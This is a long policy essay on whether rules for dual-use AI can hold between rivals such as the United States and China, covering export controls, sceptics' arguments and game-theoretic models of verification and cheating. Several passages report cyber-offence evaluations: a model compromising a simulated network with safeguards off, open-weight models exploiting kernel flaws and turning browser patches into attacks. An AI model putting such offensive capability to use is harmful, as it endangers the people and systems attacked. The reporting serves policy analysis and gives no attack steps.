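# Can governance of dual-use AI work across states with very different political systems?

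## What dual-use AI is and what it means to govern it across borders

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that has civilian uses but can also be used for military operations, intelligence work or mass harm. Governing it across borders means that governments agree to limit how companies and armies build, share or use it, or that some governments impose such limits on others. The two countries that matter most here, the United States and China, have very different political systems. Many critics think this difference makes international rules useless, because authoritarian governments will sign them and then ignore them, so the rules will restrict only the states that obey. Others answer that some limits don't require those governments' consent, and that rivals can keep agreements that serve them both. Much of this dispute depends on what each side means by a rule and what evidence it would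 accept that a rule works.

### Dual-use goods and general-purpose models

The term "dual-use" comes from export-control law, under which exporters need a licence to send listed goods, software or services to listed places or users. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 defines a dual-use item as any good, software or technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* notes that this includes anything useful for designing or making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary, also mentions intelligence and law enforcement. The 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary pact on common control lists, use much the same definition. However, CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, notes that US rules on pathogen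 research use a wider definition that includes harm to public health, crops and the environment.

The gas centrifuge is a standard example of dual-use technology. It spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that splits easily. The same machine can enrich uranium to about 5 percent for a power station or about 90 percent for a bomb. Governments can still tell the two uses apart fairly well, because few buyers have a legitimate need for centrifuges, the machines require special parts that exporters can list, and inspectors can measure enrichment from a sample.

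A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify because the same model can have both helpful and harmful uses. Programmers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2026, to find and fix faults in their code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked it to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, the model succeeded without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The third use is biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how models of the same family designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Drug developers want such proteins.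 Someone designing a pathogen would draw on some of the same knowledge, but a protein that binds to a target is far from being an organism that spreads, so the evidence for this third use is much weaker than for the other two.

A model can fix a program or design a protein using the same file of numbers on the same chips, and only the request differs. The attack did require someone to switch off the safeguards, but those are a layer the developer adds and controls. An inspector who examined the file would find nothing comparable to uranium's enrichment level.

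Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to remove the dangerous capabilities from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the model for coding work ranging from quick fixes to whole projects. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training and traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to make the target run any code the attacker chose. The released version solved 81.0 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for a version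 trained without the removal. Moonshot ran this test itself, on its own benchmark, but a company trying to look careful is unlikely to have invented such a small drop.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Software makers often publish the code of a fix some time before users receive the update, and that code can reveal where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

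Existing control lists fit dual-use AI badly. The Wassenaar and EU rules cover software made specifically for weapons and exempt software that is "generally available to the public", as CFG explains. On its face, that exemption would cover open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards, copy the files and run them on private machines where no one can monitor them. When CFG wrote, in mid-2024, no major multilateral list named advanced AI. Governments also disagreed on the label. A 2023 US executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act avoids it.

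Chips are easier to trace than software, so CFG considers controlling compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) as an alternative. The sorting problem remains, though in a milder form. Several American universities have reported holding 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for ordinary research, and it is hard to tell from a single chip what its owner is doing. CFG prefers to watch for large accumulations of chips and check their use remotely, but the chips of 2024 had no mechanism for remote checks.

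### Five instruments

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reviews several ways scholars have classified AI governance, including the distinction between hard and soft law and a six-part list that runs from ethics codes to domestic laws with effects abroad. For governments that distrust each other, it is more useful to classify instruments by whose consent they need and who enforces them.

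| Instrument | Whose consent it needs | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Every state it binds, usually with ratification at home | The other parties, sometimes helped by an inspectorate | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Political commitment | Every government that joins, without ratification | No one formally; a breach costs reputation | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 |
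| Technical standard | The bodies that draft it; users then adopt it by choice | Buyers and regulators who write it into contracts or laws | A shared procedure for testing models |
| Export control | The state that imposes it, plus any other supplier whose help it needs | That state's licensing officers, customs and courts | US chip restrictions on China since 2022 |
| Crisis channel | The governments at each end | No one; each side uses it when it sees a reason to | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |

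Export controls differ from the other instruments because they don't need the target's consent. China never agreed to the chip restrictions, so it cannot break them as a party breaks a treaty, though its companies can try to get round them. A crisis channel lets two governments talk before they mistake an accident for an attack, and it requires little of them because it doesn't limit weapons or models. The complaint that authoritarian governments break their word therefore applies most directly to treaties and political commitments, and it needs considerable adjustment to apply to the other three.

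In practice the categories overlap. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory once a law cites it. Political commitments can also draw on older treaties. For instance, the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul linked the weapon-making abilities of advanced AI to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Companies and civil society groups attend many of these meetings, but Natorski concludes that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how far anyone carries it out, even where the result is only soft law. It is therefore useful to know what kinds of states are taking part.

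### Political systems

A democratic government can lose office in a free election, and independent courts and a free press can check it between elections. An authoritarian government faces neither restraint. Political scientists classify authoritarian governments by who can restrain the leader. In a party-based regime, a ruling party controls appointments and policy, and its senior members can block or replace the leader, as the Soviet leadership replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In a personalist regime, no party, army or other elite constrains the leader. Most observers put Russia under Vladimir Putin in this group. China has a strong ruling party, but Xi Jinping has concentrated much power in his own hands, and scholars disagree about how far it has moved towards personalist rule. The Gulf monarchies fit neither type well because ruling families hold power there.

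Political systems matter here because a promise is more credible when someone at home can punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment "audience costs." Voters can impose it, and perhaps a party leadership can too, but in a personalist regime it is hard to say who would. In a democracy, however, the next government may not want what the last one promised. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that covered "dual-use foundation models" on the day he took office in January 2025.

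### Joining, compliance and effect

When people say that an international agreement works, they may mean that states join it, that the states that joined comply with it, or that the harm it addresses goes down. An agreement can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. Its effect is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that happens with it. Compliance is the share of their obligations that the parties meet. No level of compliance shows how much harm would have happened without the agreement.

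Suppose twelve states sign a treaty under which no company on their territory may train a model with more than 10²⁸ operations unless outside testers examine it first. When they sign, the largest training run in the world uses a tenth of that. Over the next five years, engineers find methods that need less computation, and nobody comes near the limit. Inspectors visit every large data centre and find no breach. Meanwhile, criminals use models below the limit to break into hospitals 200 times a year, as often as they would have without the treaty. Every state has joined and complies, but H₀ and H₁ are both 200, so the treaty has not reduced harm. Real treaties can also look more effective than they are, because states tend to sign the ones they would have obeyed anyway (a selection effect).

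The limit could instead be low enough to restrict what states would otherwise do. Without the treaty, each of the twelve states would host ten untested training runs a year, 120 in all. With it, nine states comply and host none, while three cheat and still host ten each, for a total of 30. Compliance is only 75 percent, yet untested runs have fallen by three quarters.

Whether the harm falls with the number of untested runs depends on how it arises. If each untested run adds its own share of danger, the treaty has done a lot of good despite the cheats. If a single dangerous model is enough to cause the harm, because any criminal can use it once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, 30 untested runs may be nearly as bad as 120. Economists call the second case a weakest-link problem. The critics' argument is much stronger in that case, and it would be just as strong if the three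 cheats were democracies.

### Which states can build frontier models

The number of countries that could be the weak link depends on who can build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In late 2026, American and Chinese companies lead. According to the German broadcaster DW, China was once as much as five years behind the United States in top-tier AI and now lags by a few months.

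*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had better models in private for some time. Kimi was even closer to the leader on another index at its launch in October, when it scored 55 and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

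On hacking, which matters more for dual-use questions, the gap looks wider. In October 2026 Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Some individual tests showed larger differences. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. On a simulated network attack of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Estimates also vary with the model and the test. CAISI had judged another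 Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier in general ability that spring. A fair estimate of the lag at the end of 2026 is about three months in general ability and perhaps half a year in hacking.

Far more states can run such a model than can build one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, a common form of compression, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of about eighteen H100 chips, though running the model takes some additional memory. A university with a hundred of those chips could run it. For now, an agreement on building frontier models depends mainly on the US and Chinese governments, while an agreement on using models a few months older would have to cover almost every government and many private groups.

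## The argument that international rules fail where authoritarian governments are not bound

Critics who make this argument mostly have China in mind. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible. In Washington, the doubt does not divide neatly by party. Before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the news site Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and expected talks to involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, wanted the talks to produce "some kind of international agreement".

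The argument has five steps:

1. Rules on dangerous AI work only if they bind every state that can build it.
2. States keep such rules because they share the norms behind them, or because courts, the press and voters at home make them.
3. Authoritarian governments don't share the norms and don't face those checks.
4. Other states could not see or punish their breaches.
5. The rules therefore hold back only the states that obey, and shift power to the states that don't.

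Distrust of authoritarian governments is not enough to reach the conclusion in the last step. A government with no independent courts might still keep an agreement if it expected others to detect and punish cheating, so the critic also has to show that cheating would go undetected or unpunished. If states in general keep agreements because they benefit from doing so, it matters much less whether a government has courts and newspapers to answer to. The first step is meant to rule out a fallback in which democracies limit their own companies and accept that China won't. The list also leaves out the assumption that the limits would reduce a state's power, which is true of a cap on training runs but not of a crisis channel.

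### The sceptics' reasons

The fullest statement of this argument is by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They think Beijing wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, it plans to cheat. Treaties have the force of law in the United States and allied countries, so people there will more or less obey them, while the Communist Party will make sure that people in China don't. Second, China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Dodge and Hochberg see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to write the rules, delay the leading country and spread that country's technology to China and its allies.

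They support the charge of planned cheating with older German and Soviet examples and with China's record on trade agreements, where they say it takes the benefits and avoids the obligations. They cite no Chinese document or official describing such a plan. McBride and Thierer (2025) point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI, and they take the refusal as a sign that illiberal states won't take part in AI agreements. That may be right, but the refusal fits badly with the charge of planned cheating, because a government that meant to sign rules and ignore them would have little reason to turn down a harmless one.

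McBride and Thierer also object that nobody agrees on what the rules should say. People within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "fair" model looks like, so countries with different traditions are even less likely to agree, and some limits on models might conflict with American free-speech law. They further argue that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give. They note that companies had refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes.

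That last piece of evidence is out of date. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, reports that by late 2026 AISI had tested OpenAI's leading model with its cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. However, the companies have reason to trust these evaluators, and letting in inspectors who answer to a rival government would be much harder.

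The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the Beijing summit, recommends that the United States talk to China but sign nothing binding. Its argument barely mentions political systems. A treaty can fail because a party openly withdraws and builds what it likes while the others have planned around the limits, as Japan did in the 1930s. It can also fail because a party stays in and cheats secretly, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The institute argues that both happen when breaches are hard to verify and easy to commit, and that AI is worse on both counts than warships were. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do.

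The institute also worries about who conducts the talks. China sent foreign ministry officials without technical training to the earlier talks, and the United States put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the new ones. The institute fears that finance officials will want binding commitments and metrics that look like summit results. It would welcome a crisis hotline and voluntary norms, since neither would slow American companies.

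### Values and incentives

People who say that China won't follow AI rules may mean that its political system has the wrong values, or that any government in its position would cheat. These claims need different evidence, but critics often conflate them. McBride and Thierer write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", just after writing that nations in general cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat. If the general claim is true, it also applies to the United States.

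Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the US House of Representatives that AI built in authoritarian nations will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it want. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also holds that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms.

This may be a good reason to want democracies ahead, but it has little to do with whether China would keep an agreement. A Chinese model could repeat the party's line on Taiwan while its developer kept a promise to stop it from helping people make nerve gas. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's views on China, goes further, arguing that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people and does not show that it threatens anyone else. That conclusion seems hasty, because a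 government that no court or newspaper can investigate will find it easier to keep a programme secret. But this problem comes from the lack of domestic checks, and it would exist even if the government's values were excellent.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by McGuire, is the best statement of the claim about incentives. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and thinks Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models. At the only official AI talks of the Biden years, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire concludes that China won't accept or keep serious limits so long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals. McGuire argues that China would become much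 more likely to comply if tighter export controls stretched the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because it would then fear detection and punishment.

In this account China's political system stays the same and only its circumstances change. McGuire therefore rejects the second step of the argument, that states keep rules because of norms or domestic checks, but agrees with other sceptics that no good agreement is available now. McGuire says an agreement today would be impossible to verify and expects better American models to make detection possible later, but does not explain how. The lead also seems to have shrunk since, to about three months in general ability, though on a different measure.

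The sceptics also disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg say it strongly favours AI arms control. McGuire says it has long refused substantive arms control of any kind, and that leading Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions in such talks. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

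All of them could be partly right, because different kinds of limits affect the gap between countries differently. Suppose American models score 100 on some scale of ability and Chinese models score 70. If both countries agree to stop at 110, the United States can gain 10 points and China can gain 40, so China can catch up. If they instead agree to improve by no more than 10 percent a year, and both improve by that much, China stays at 70 percent of the American level for as long as the deal lasts. A country that is behind should like the first deal and dislike the second, so the side that is behind won't always want limits.

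### Are the norms Western?

McBride and Thierer doubt that countries without a democratic and liberal outlook would join an AI agreement. People often express this doubt by saying that AI rules rest on "Western norms", which is true of some rules. For example, the Biden administration signed a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which a one-party state could not honour without changing its political system.

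Rules against mass harm are different, because a government need not be liberal to oppose terrorists making a pathogen. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether a company built it in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and McGuire, though sceptical, agrees that both countries want to keep such models from release. Some evidence suggests that the concern extends to loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a six-day visit to China in April 2026 by three American researchers, who came away convinced that there was a basis for structured talks on the subject. They were private visitors, though, and their hosts gave up nothing by agreeing with them.

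Western states may not keep to Western norms themselves. In *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance*, Diya (2024) argues that authoritarian values run through democracies too. Diya's examples include COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether more than a million defendants would reoffend. It wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk twice as often as white ones. Diya also cites a 2019 count in which 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance and 32 used surveillance technology from American firms. Germany's 2017 law on illegal online content became a template for censorship in 13 countries, according to the think tank Justitia.

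These examples vary in strength. COMPAS shows that a democracy can use a biased tool, which is bad but not authoritarian. The surveillance exports are better evidence, because American companies sold to governments that could turn the technology on their critics. The German case shows how a rule that is fairly safe under independent courts can become dangerous without them, which supports the sceptics' view that domestic institutions matter. None of the examples shows a democracy breaking an international agreement.

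The American government's behaviour is more relevant to that question. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration placed an export control directive on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes American policy as a de facto licensing regime for the country's own models. So the US government can restrain its companies without a treaty, but it can also reverse a decision within a month, and it has rejected global AI rules outright.

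This weakens the contrast that Dodge and Hochberg draw. The rule of law binds a government only to its laws. If the United States ratified a treaty and Congress wrote it into statute, courts could make companies obey, and the United States would probably comply better than China. But courts could not enforce a president's purely political commitment.

### How much the argument rules out

The strong version of the argument is that no agreement with authoritarian governments can limit AI. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this, putting the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero" and calling multilateral AI frameworks "an attack vector".

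In 2024, after a year of diplomacy, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. This counts against the strong version of the argument, at least if that version is that nobody can reach an agreement. A sceptic can reply that neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway. If so, they gave up nothing by agreeing, and we can infer little about how they would treat a promise that went against their interests.

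That reply leads to a weaker and more plausible claim, that the two sides can make shallow agreements but not deep ones, which require a state to give up something it would otherwise do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a deep agreement that would postpone AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades. Its supporters admit that it would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer even though no slowdown is coming. This would not require the United States to trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own work, according to the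 paper.

Other sceptics object only to agreements without inspection. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Wagman thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and identifies verification as the difficulty. Amodei would keep export controls in the meantime and opposes stopping AI development, partly because an authoritarian state might then develop the technology first.

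The most modest version of the argument covers only agreements on rights. It is probably correct, because a government that depends on censorship can't promise to end it and remain the same kind of government. But this version doesn't settle whether agreements about weapons, accidents and terrorism can work, and most of the dispute over dual-use AI is about those.

### What would count against each premise

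Many supporters of global governance agree with sceptics that rules must bind every capable state, but they conclude that China must be included rather than that rules are hopeless. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and admit other countries once they met its standards. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever side their government was on, so risks with global consequences need rules that apply globally.

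The premise would be wrong if limits in only some states clearly reduced the harm. Serious AI-assisted attacks might, for example, become rarer after the leading developers adopted safeguards, even if others did not. That could happen if most attackers used the leading models and had no good substitute, but it is less likely once an open-weight model catches up. Singer (2026) argued in May that the United States and China would have to lay the foundation for everyone else. If so, rules could begin with two governments even if they eventually had to cover nearly all.

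To refute the second premise, one would look for authoritarian governments that kept promises requiring sacrifice when no court or voter could make them, and for democracies that broke such promises even though courts and voters could object. A landlocked dictatorship that keeps a treaty limiting aircraft carriers would not count, because it gives up nothing by complying.

The third premise combines a claim about norms with a claim about checks. The claim about norms would weaken if China restricted its own companies over the same dangers that worry other governments, especially where it gained no diplomatic credit for doing so. Moonshot AI's attempt to remove hacking abilities from Kimi K3.1 Pro is a small piece of evidence of this kind, but it concerns a company, and the effect was slight. The claim about checks would weaken if senior party figures could punish a leader for breaking an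 agreement. An authoritarian government lacks checks on its rulers, but it may have more power than a democracy to make its companies obey once it decides to.

The fourth premise, that breaches would go unseen and unpunished, can be tested fairly directly. Two governments could run an exercise in which they hide a forbidden training run and see whether inspectors find it. A real forbidden run would also count against the premise if an intelligence service detected it and the violator lost more from the penalty than it had gained from the breach.

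The best argument for this premise concerns the difficulty of inspecting AI, not authoritarianism. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make it in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's military. To check an AI model, Vaynman and Volpe argue, they would probably need its algorithms, its training data and plans for its use, which would expose military and commercial secrets across the economy. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control and say that AI falls into it "regardless of political conditions". If they are right, two democracies that distrusted each other would have the same problem.

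They nevertheless propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware. Rocketry provides a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers looked alike in the 1960s, until the superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launchers above ground. The silos were meant to protect the missiles, but they also made the two easier to tell apart.

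The last part of the argument is its conclusion, that rules shift power to those who break them. It would be evidence against this if a state kept a limit for years without losing ground to states that ignored it, or if a state cheated in secret and gained no useful advantage. By approving of hotlines, the R Street Institute already accepts that some arrangements don't weaken the states that join them. Many people in China worry that limits that do reduce a state's power would favour the United States. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing at which an American visitor mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese participant replied. But the same limits can't shift the balance of power against both countries, so if each side thinks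 a draft would favour the other, at least one is mistaken.

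## How rivals without shared values can keep an agreement

For some harms, critics are right that rules on dangerous AI work only if they bind every state that can build it. For others, two governments may be enough, and they can keep an agreement even if they dislike and distrust each other.

### How many governments a rule needs

Some harms require only one careless or hostile state. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Such a list is far from a weapon, but if a small company can produce it with so little effort, so can laboratories in many countries. A rule against such searches has to hold nearly everywhere. If each of the 193 members of the United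 Nations independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all of them would keep it is about 1 in 20,000, compared with about 90 percent for two states.

Other harms can come only from the leading states. The American and Chinese militaries might each deploy untested AI, fearing the other will do so first, or a developer might lose control of a model stronger than any that other countries can build. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the frontier chips and models. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover all of them.

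Parties are also less tempted to cheat when there are few of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) explains the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that if the parties share equally in the harm each one causes, a cheat's share of that harm shrinks as the group grows, while its gain stays the same. A cheat bears half the harm it causes in a group of two, but only about half a percent in a group of 193.

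The two leading governments could stop the release of a model that helps people make pathogens, but once it was published, nearly every government would have to police it. Stopping the release would protect everyone else until developers in other countries caught up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think this kind of arrangement, in which states stop a technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use, is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent, the nuclear non-proliferation regime. However, they could not find a clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a powerful weapon that had no substitute. A deep limit on American and Chinese frontier models might be the first such case.

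### Self-enforcing agreements

The critics' second premise is that states keep rules because they share the norms behind them, or because courts, the press and voters force them to. This poorly explains agreements between enemies. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes some that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and it doesn't show how many the parties kept. But it also includes agreements between evenly matched rivals, such as the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

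A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China each decide every year whether to restrain their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
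| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rivals play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets a rival 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

Now suppose they play every year without end. Let d be the discount factor, the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today. Let p be the chance that a government detects the other's cheating in the year it happens. If either detects cheating, both race from then on.

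A government that cheats for one year gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other side detects it, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year. That is a loss of 2 a year starting next year, which is worth 2d/(1 − d) today. The loss happens with probability p, so restraint pays when:

2 ≤ p × 2d/(1 − d), or p ≥ (1 − d)/d

With d at 0.9, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. Inspectors could miss eight out of nine violations in a given year and cheating would still bring no gain. Cheating every year until caught would not help either, since at exactly this threshold it brings an expected total of 30 in today's terms, the same as never cheating.

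Dasdan proves a general version of this condition. The proof also shows that no other scheme of punishments using the same public evidence could sustain permanent restraint with less detection, provided that a cheat can always get at least the payoff from racing. But nobody has measured d or p for AI, so 11 percent is only an illustration.

This calculation doesn't depend on norms or courts. A government with courts and voters might face an extra penalty at home for being caught, but halving the threshold in this example would take a penalty of 18, equal to the entire future loss from racing. The second premise is therefore wrong as a general claim about why states keep agreements, though it could still be right about AI if detection or punishment is too weak.

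Punishing violations is difficult. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published Dodge and Hochberg's attack on AI arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a government acted on only half the breaches it detected, the threshold would double to 22 percent. The weakness lies with the government responsible for punishing violations, which in the institute's example is a democracy.

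Racing permanently is also an extreme punishment, because it hurts the country that imposes it. Governments would be tempted to forgive each other. If they raced for only three years and then returned to restraint, the threshold would rise to 41 percent. Permanent punishment is especially harmful when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly report cheating in 5 percent of the years in which both sides comply, the agreement lasts about 20 years on average. Countries then have less to lose by cheating, so the chance of an alarm when one cheats has to be at least 21 percent.

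### When cheating might win the race

Many people think AI differs from most weapons because the country that gets ahead might win a lasting advantage. Suppose each year of cheating brings a 2 percent chance of winning such an advantage, worth 100. The expected yearly payoff from cheating then rises from 5 to 7. The gain over restraint doubles from 2 to 4, while the loss after detection stays the same, so the threshold doubles to 2(1 − d)/d, or 22 percent at d = 0.9.

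| Discount factor | Detection needed, no prize | Detection needed, with the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 67% | No level is enough |

Deterring a state from cheating for a prize worth 800 would require certain detection, even at d = 0.9. With a larger prize, even certain punishment later would not be enough, so the other side would have to detect the cheating early enough to stop it from succeeding.

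*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long that would leave governments to respond. It models a pause between a leader and a rival six months behind. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret programme in time is enough to deter it. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 12 months to reach the leader if it starts on the first day, and less than six if it starts after two years. Detecting a programme in time therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on. After about 19 months, that monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement if it cost twice as much.

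Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 19 months are not a forecast. The more useful result is that agreements become harder to keep as rivals become more evenly matched. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement to hold in the main example. This somewhat supports McGuire's view that a larger American lead would make a deal easier, although McGuire's reason was that China would fear punishment more.

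Deterring a government from cheating also doesn't ensure that cheating would fail. At Gan's threshold, a government that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. That may be tolerable if a breach would only slightly reduce the other side's influence, but not if one breach could cause a catastrophe.

An agreement could instead make cheating less useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. Agreements that rely only on verification may do badly on this measure, because a country that has promised to leave its chips idle can turn them on the next day. Controls built into the chips might slow it down.

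The stakes of a race also depend on what the winner would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to convince its rival that it would not exploit a decisive advantage, because the rival might otherwise attack first. If the state succeeded, the rival would have less reason to race. Convincing the rival in advance seems hard, since a state that planned to exploit its advantage would make the same promise.

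### Where political systems matter

Political systems affect this calculation in at least three ways, one of which is the leader's time horizon. Suppose a leader values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, has a 16 percent chance of losing power each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The discount factor is then about 0.8, and the detection threshold is 25 percent instead of 11 percent. An authoritarian leader without term limits may look further ahead than a president in a final term, but one who fears a coup may not, and theory alone can't show which case is more common.

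Governments also differ in how much they value mutual restraint. If a government values it at 4 instead of 3, it gains less by cheating and has more to lose, so the threshold at d = 0.9 falls to about 4 percent. If it values restraint at 2, the threshold rises to 33 percent. A government doesn't have to be liberal to value restraint highly. A ruling party that wants to control everything in its country has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control.

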